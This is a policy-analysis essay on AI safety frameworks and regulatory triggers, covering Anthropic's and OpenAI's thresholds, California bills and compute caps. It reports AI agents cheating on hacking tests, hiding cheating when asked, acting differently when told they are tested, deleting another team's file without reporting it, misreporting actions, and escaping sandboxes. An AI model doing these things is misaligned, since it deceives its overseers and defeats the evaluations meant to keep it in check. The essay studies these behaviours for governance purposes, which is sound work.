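Thresholds that sound similar can be set at very different levels. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement, Critical, can be met by a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace. A model that tripled the pace would exceed Anthropic's threshold but, on this measure, fall below OpenAI's Critical level.

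### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 8 July and was still in force in early December (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold for AI research matters because a model that speeds up this research could lead to more capable successors before anyone has learned to control them.

The company's changelog, Anthropic (2026), shows how the definition has changed. In March 2025 the policy set two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The February 2026 version referred instead to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April the company clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

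The clarification makes a large difference. Suppose progress depends equally on research work and on computing power:

Progress = (research work)^0.5 × (computing power)^0.5

If AI doubles researchers' output and computing power stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Researchers would have to become four times as productive for progress to double. A model could therefore be well past the threshold on one reading and well short of it on the other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes since the previous report.

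This threshold is difficult to test for because no set of exam questions measures the pace of a whole field, and the pace becomes visible only after researchers have used a model for months. Anthropic would also have to separate the model's contribution from the effects of more chips and more staff. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older threshold for entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

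If a model crossed the older threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main ways a model with bad goals could do harm and explained how the company had reduced those risks. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This was a sensible way to deal with an uncertain test, since a false alarm would only mean that the company had written an unnecessary report.

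The August report takes a similar form and argues for several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly and that severe hidden misalignment (goals that conflict with what the developer intended) is very unlikely. It describes safeguards such as sandboxes, filters that block some actions, and software that reviews how employees use the models. In one section, Claude, which belongs to the family of models being assessed, reviews the assessment.

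So the threshold mostly triggers more analysis and monitoring by the developer. Even where a framework starts from something like an outcome standard, it largely adds another management-based duty.

### Commitments that Anthropic loosened

The first version of the policy went further, stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

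In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.1 lists the thresholds in a table next to the company's own planned safeguards, in a section on what the whole industry should do. The employee who led the rewriting defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. It accepts that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

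The company also made smaller changes. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Other changes made the policy stricter or more open. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports on all models in use, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some control over Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. Outsiders can now read more about the company's risks, but the company has promised less about what it will do if those risks are high.

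On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which has a section on "voluntary actions". Earlier that month, Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

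While it lasts, a voluntary pause protects the public as much as a required one. But the company can end it at any time, and the pause covers general release rather than training, which the original commitment covered.

### What a capability test can establish

Capability tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. Writing a working attack on a well-defended computer system proves that a model has that ability, but a model may fail only because it had poor tools or too little time.

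A model's chance of completing a task at least once depends heavily on how many times it tries. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If testers run 100 attempts and see no successes, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% success rate, a criminal who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts matter most for tasks such as hacking, where an attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

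A developer can keep a model below a threshold by testing it less thoroughly. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. Its policy also called for a safety buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area the company had not designed its tests to establish that buffer.

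Scores can also be too high. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Some scores were five times as high as they should have been. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. One found it in 0.3% of the logs for a well-known hacking benchmark.

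The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the models' cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, though for four models such instructions sometimes made cheating more common. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them did not disclose the cheating when asked.

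A model that cheats on a capability test may appear to cross a threshold it has not reached, while deliberate underperformance may hide that a model has crossed one. Inspectors have to read the records of each attempt to find either problem, so the final score alone would not be enough for a law to rely on.

Models may also act differently when they detect that they are being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in laboratory tests than on the road. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

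This is tentative evidence from a few days' work on one task, and the model was told about the test instead of detecting it. Anthropic's August report treats the general problem as unsolved and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Misbehaviour that testers can count

Ordinary cheating is common enough to measure directly. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

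The table gives results for six of the 20 models. The Claude and Grok results come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
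| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A regulator could base an outcome standard on a measure like this. With 1,000 independent runs, a measured rate of 8% would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points. The gaps between models are also much too wide to be due to chance, and two models from the same developer released within a week of each other differ by a factor of more than two. Developers evidently have considerable control over the result.

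Choosing the test is difficult. On the benchmark that peralice and colleagues were developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On Gray Swan, both models have the same rate, 4.1%. Both would therefore exceed a legal limit of 5% on the first test and meet it on the second. A single rate also counts a trivial shortcut the same as a destroyed file, just as the old Salmonella test did not distinguish a few bacteria from millions.

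Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did ten million similar tasks a day would cheat in about 80,000 of them.

The link between cheating and catastrophic risk is less clear. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view in its title, and some evidence supports it. InternetUA describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a model, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because a model could be honest in everyday tasks and still give expert help to someone building a weapon.

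Gray Swan tests that danger separately by trying to get past the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse failed in 2.9% of single attempts, but this figure understates what a persistent attacker can do. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would get through at least once about 77% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused a trick once will often refuse it again.

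### Numerical limits on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose limits on risk itself, expressed as the likelihood of a given amount of harm, and would use them mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Ideally, regulators would set these limits, because the public bears much of the risk. If risk estimates become more reliable, the limits could be used more directly.

To see how a risk limit leads to a capability threshold, suppose a government will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills over 1,000 people. Experts estimate that 20 groups a year would try to get the model's help, and that each has a 5% chance of defeating its safeguards:

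Yearly risk = groups × chance of defeating safeguards × added chance of a successful attack

1/10,000 = 20 × 5% × added chance

The added chance of success can be at most 1 in 10,000 for each group that gets the model's help. No experiment could measure so small an effect, since a trial with 100 volunteers could not reliably detect a difference of even a few percentage points. The developer could instead improve the safeguards. If only one group in 1,000 could defeat them, the permitted increase would rise to 1 in 200, which is still too small to test directly.

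The calculation is still useful because it makes the developer state its assumptions and shows how much depends on the safeguards. But if two experts disagree by a factor of ten about each of the three inputs, their answers could differ by a factor of 1,000.

Nuclear power is the usual model for such limits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows a nuclear risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also uses a more practical benchmark, which is that a reactor's core should be seriously damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

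Engineers estimate that figure by breaking an accident into steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators both fail in 1 of 500 such cases, and its staff then fail to restore cooling in time in 1 of 10:

1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per year

The plant meets the benchmark if the inputs are right. Engineers can check many of them against past power cuts and thousands of tests of the same types of generator. The method is weaker when one event causes several failures at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators. If the chance of both generators failing were 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 500, the example plant's risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the benchmark.

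AI developers have almost none of this failure data, and they replace models too quickly to build a long record. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so one copy monitoring another is not an independent safeguard. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together. Attackers, unlike earthquakes and worn pumps, also adapt to safeguards.

Anthropic's August report therefore states its conclusions largely in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". This is more honest than giving unsupported precise figures, but it makes the conclusions hard to check. One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, a fiftyfold difference. A regulator could not compare such phrases with a numerical limit.

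Developers can set numerical targets for parts of the problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an automated system that finds at least as many serious ways around the company's biological weapons filters as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal almost three months early. It set the goal and judged the result itself, but an auditor could repeat the comparison.

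### Whether developers comply

There is little evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and nobody routinely audits them. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (lead author Scott Singer) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify what they say. The review treats the verification part as unfinished. The state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be, and the review says California needs to strengthen the organisations that could evaluate models and assess developers' claims. ARI's complaint about verification therefore still largely holds.

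An early dispute illustrates the problem with self-written standards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. To rule on the allegation, a regulator would first have to decide what the framework required.

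The clearest lapses a developer has admitted are those Anthropic disclosed in 2024, before SB 53, though the company considered the risk minimal. Some tests had been late, and Anthropic responded partly by allowing itself more time. Under SB 53, developers can still change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and their reasons for it.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal tests can affect what a company does. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in one test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of whether it reported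 its actions accurately, according to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026).

These evaluations tested how the model behaved, not whether it could build a weapon. Such behaviour is frequent enough to measure, which probably made the decision easier to defend inside the company. But the evaluations compared the model with the previous one, so a series of models that each just matched the last would pass without ever becoming safe. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on to have the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so the delay seems to have led to a better model, at least on behaviour that testers can count.

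No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and SB 53 sets no score for either test. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit but argues that a private firm should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A competitor with the same results could have released its model if its own framework allowed it.

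## Proposals to change what triggers AI duties

SB 53 lists what California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions. The list is useful for comparing the triggers that companies, scholars and lawmakers have proposed.

### California's tests for a definition

The California Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell, before training or deploying a model, that SB 53 will apply. It must also consider how simple this is to determine and whether outside parties can verify it. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

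The current definitions do well on advance notice and simplicity, since a developer knows its planned compute and last year's revenue. They do worse on verification, because developers do not have to disclose their compute.

None of these tests measures danger. A law could pass all of them even if it selected developers by something irrelevant, such as the first letter of their names. The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier", which could mean raising the threshold as models grow, even if models that fall below it are still dangerous. Each proposal therefore needs a separate assessment of which dangerous models it would likely miss and which safe ones it would likely cover.

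### A lower compute threshold for large developers

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that meet this test:

Covered = training compute above 10^25 AND (AI revenue above $500 million a year OR AI research spending above $1 billion a year)

The compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in California's SB 53. It could cover many models that SB 53 excludes, including any Claude models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

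In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected again on 30 November, arguing that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

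The size conditions in the June framework answer most of this objection. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a $60 million research budget could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but it would have no duties under the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the draft kept the size conditions, Sacks was wrong about small firms.

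His argument about "eventually" is stronger. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million figure for inflation, but AI revenue can grow much faster than prices. A firm that earned $60 million from AI and doubled that revenue every year would pass $500 million in just over three years. It would no longer be small, but its models might still be far behind the best. If the threshold covers firms it shouldn't, they will probably be mid-sized firms like this one.

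Anthropic's test is also more complicated than California's, which uses total revenue. Suppose five million people subscribe to an office program, and the company adds an AI assistant and raises the monthly price from $20 to $25. If only the extra $5 counts as AI revenue, the company makes $300 million a year from AI and is below the threshold. If the whole subscription counts, it makes $1.5 billion and is above it. An outsider could see the price but not how the company divided it between the office program and the assistant.

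Critics who wanted a stronger bill objected more to the draft's duties and enforcement than to its compute threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that evaluators could certify themselves and that the bill would override state laws such as SB 53. The draft also set a much stricter trigger for blocking a model, which had to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Officials would have to prove this in court, and Hashim notes that the court would owe no deference to them or to the independent evaluators. Lowering the compute threshold would give officials information about more models but would not make it easier to block one.

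### Triggers based on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. The trigger could be a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change quickly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute has weaknesses as a trigger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before answering, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also getting harder to define. If a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, a lawmaker must decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, running it becomes part of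 training. A covered model might also discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but states could choose different answers, and developers would have a reason to look for the most convenient ones.

A company trigger avoids most of these questions, and it covers dangers that are not tied to a single model, such as an employee stealing research secrets. It also gives good advance notice, because a company knows its budget before the year starts.

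Spending is hard to verify because developers record rented and purchased computing differently. A developer that rents $1.1 billion of computing in a year would normally record the full amount as an expense that year. A developer that buys $1.1 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years would record only $220 million a year, and could stay below a $1 billion threshold for research spending. An earlier Anthropic proposal, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, addressed this by also counting capital spending, which the June version leaves out.

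California lawmakers are considering a trigger that combines compute and research spending. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which would strengthen SB 53. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table applies three tests to five invented developers.

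| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's June proposal | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: 5 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion AI revenue, $10 billion research | Full duties | Covered | Full duties |
| Start-up with no product: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $800 million research | Lighter duties | Not covered | Full duties |
| Large company with an efficient model: 6 × 10^25 operations, $3 billion AI revenue, $2 billion research | Not covered | Covered | Full duties |
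| Small company: 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million AI revenue, $40 million research | Not covered | Not covered | Lighter duties |
| Small company with a distilled model: 3 × 10^24 operations, $20 million AI revenue, $15 million research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Research spending is a better measure of size than revenue because a start-up can spend investors' money on a very capable model for years before it sells anything.

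A trigger based only on research spending of more than $100 million would cover the first three developers and miss both small companies. The main objection to company triggers is that a small or foreign firm may build a dangerous model cheaply. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, would have cost about $2.3 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. A state official may also be unable to obtain a foreign firm's accounts, and anyone can use the firm's model if it publishes the weights.

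Two things weaken the objection. A training run is only part of what a model costs, so a firm with a cheap final run may still have a large research budget. And a firm that copies the leaders is usually behind them. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation mainly to show governments what the newest systems can do, and they expect those systems to come from five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Regulators who watch those firms should learn about a new danger before a small company can reproduce it.

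But learning about a danger does not prevent it. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes a $100 million training run today would cost about $11 million to reproduce two years later. By then, the government may have learned of the danger through a company trigger that does not cover the firm now posing it.

### Triggers based on capability

A legislature could cover a small company with a distilled model by basing duties on what the model can do. Anthropic expects this may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train.

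One proposal would cover any model that scores close to the best on a set of benchmarks. Suppose the best model scores 80 out of 100 and the law covers every model within ten points of it. A model that scores 75 is covered. If a competitor releases a model that scores 95, the law stops covering the model that scored 75, although its capabilities have not changed. If the benchmarks become so easy that the best models all score near 100, the law may cover dozens of ordinary models because they are within ten points of the best.

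This trigger would not give developers advance notice, since a developer cannot know its model's score before training or predict what its competitors will release. Outsiders could check the scores of released models, but not those of models that a company uses only internally. A fixed score threshold would keep covering a dangerous model after better ones appeared. Both versions would depend on tests that a model can fail on purpose.

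Lawmakers could also list the dangerous traits that trigger legal restrictions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine reported in November that it would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and the article's headline claimed that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

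A list of traits is more closely tied to the harm than a count of operations, and it would apply equally to rich and poor companies. But some traits appear only during training, so a developer might not discover that a system was illegal until after building it. Errors are also far more serious when the duty is a ban. A trait such as "able to improve itself" would need a very precise definition, because developers already use models to help write the code for new ones.

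In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that it was too early for such triggers, because researchers disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them. That argument is weaker now that agents have broken into other companies' systems, but timing is still a problem.

### Triggers based on incidents and near misses

An incident trigger would place duties on a developer after one of its models did something dangerous, whatever the model's compute or the company's size. It could cover developers that every other trigger missed. If a careless developer had a 40% chance each year of a serious escape by one of its models, the trigger would have about a 64% chance of applying within two years. If the trigger instead required a disaster with a 1% chance each year, its chance of applying in that time would be only about 2%.

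What developers must report therefore depends on the definition of an incident. Anthropic's June framework removes the injury requirement for stolen model weights but keeps it for loss of control, so, like SB 53, it would have required a report of the Hugging Face attack only if the deception clause applied. OpenAI's August request to California would have covered the attack.

AB 1 would also extend reporting to incidents like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan argues that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer information, as it did for much of what happened that summer.

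These are duties to report, and another trigger would still have to identify the developers that owe them. If an incident also brought a developer under heavier duties, the developer would have a reason to report fewer incidents. One of the December bills would go further and make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). That liability would give developers a strong reason to contain their models, but also to stay quiet about an escape that no one else noticed.

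Outsiders can verify some incidents without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did when it detected the break-in. But a failed sandbox escape has no victim to report it, so officials would need access to the developer's logs or a report from an employee. Incident triggers also give no advance notice, so they are a poor substitute for a compute or spending threshold but a reasonable addition to one.

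### State standards and the December bills

California's November review recommended state-set standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

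Covering "all AI companies" would include most of the companies that a narrower trigger would wrongly leave out, but it could also include a huge number that don't need the duties. For example, a five-person firm that trains a model to sort invoices would need independent testers at every stage. The state could set lighter standards for such firms, but it would then need a trigger to identify them.

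The main bills introduced on 7 December are narrower. AB 1 would require frontier developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would cover more companies and extend to model development. The extension to development could close a possible gap in SB 53's coverage of models still in training.

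AB 1 has a good chance of reducing misses while adding only a modest burden. It covers four of the five developers in the table, and the small one gets only the lighter duties. A firm just above $100 million in research spending is the most likely to face duties out of proportion to its risk. "Frontier" research will also need a definition that an accountant can apply, or companies will classify their spending as something else.

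Other bills in the package would restrict development directly. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that they include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which Mowshowitz identifies as SB 11. He endorses a different bill, SB 27, and says he would not have supported it a year earlier. The Legislature has not yet considered any of these bills.

### A cap on compute as the duty

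SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, uses compute differently from every threshold above. Large frontier developers would have to report each month how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the bill would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems. The Office of Emergency Services could set the limits and require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

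SB 27's cap on research compute is a duty, not a trigger. Under AB 1, a developer that passes 10^25 operations can continue if it accepts the duties. SB 27 requires a developer it already covers to keep its research compute below the cap, much like the limit on burning coal in the earlier pollution example.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. Suppose again that AI progress depends equally on research work and computing power:

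Progress after the cut = (20 ÷ 66)^0.5 ≈ 0.55 of the earlier pace

Progress would slow by about 45%. But if AI tools made the company's researchers 3.3 times as productive, progress would return to its earlier pace without the company breaking the limit. A limit on a factory's coal use has the same weakness if the factory can switch to another polluting fuel.

A cap set as a share of compute also grows with the company. Under a 20% cap, a developer with one million chips could use 200,000 of them for this research. If it bought 2.3 million more and used most of them to serve customers, it could use 660,000 for the research, as many as before the cap. The start-up with no product would be much worse off. With no customers to serve, it would have to use 80% of its compute for safety work or leave chips idle. An absolute limit would avoid both problems, but officials would have to decide how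 much research is safe.

The cap does well on two of California's tests, because a developer can plan its computing in advance and the monthly reports would give outsiders something to check. It does less well on simplicity, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and a company would prefer to call this safety work.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, but they think a basic version would be too easy to evade. With extra auditing, they estimate that the error could fall to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported being at the 20% limit could be using 26%, which is 30% more than the limit.
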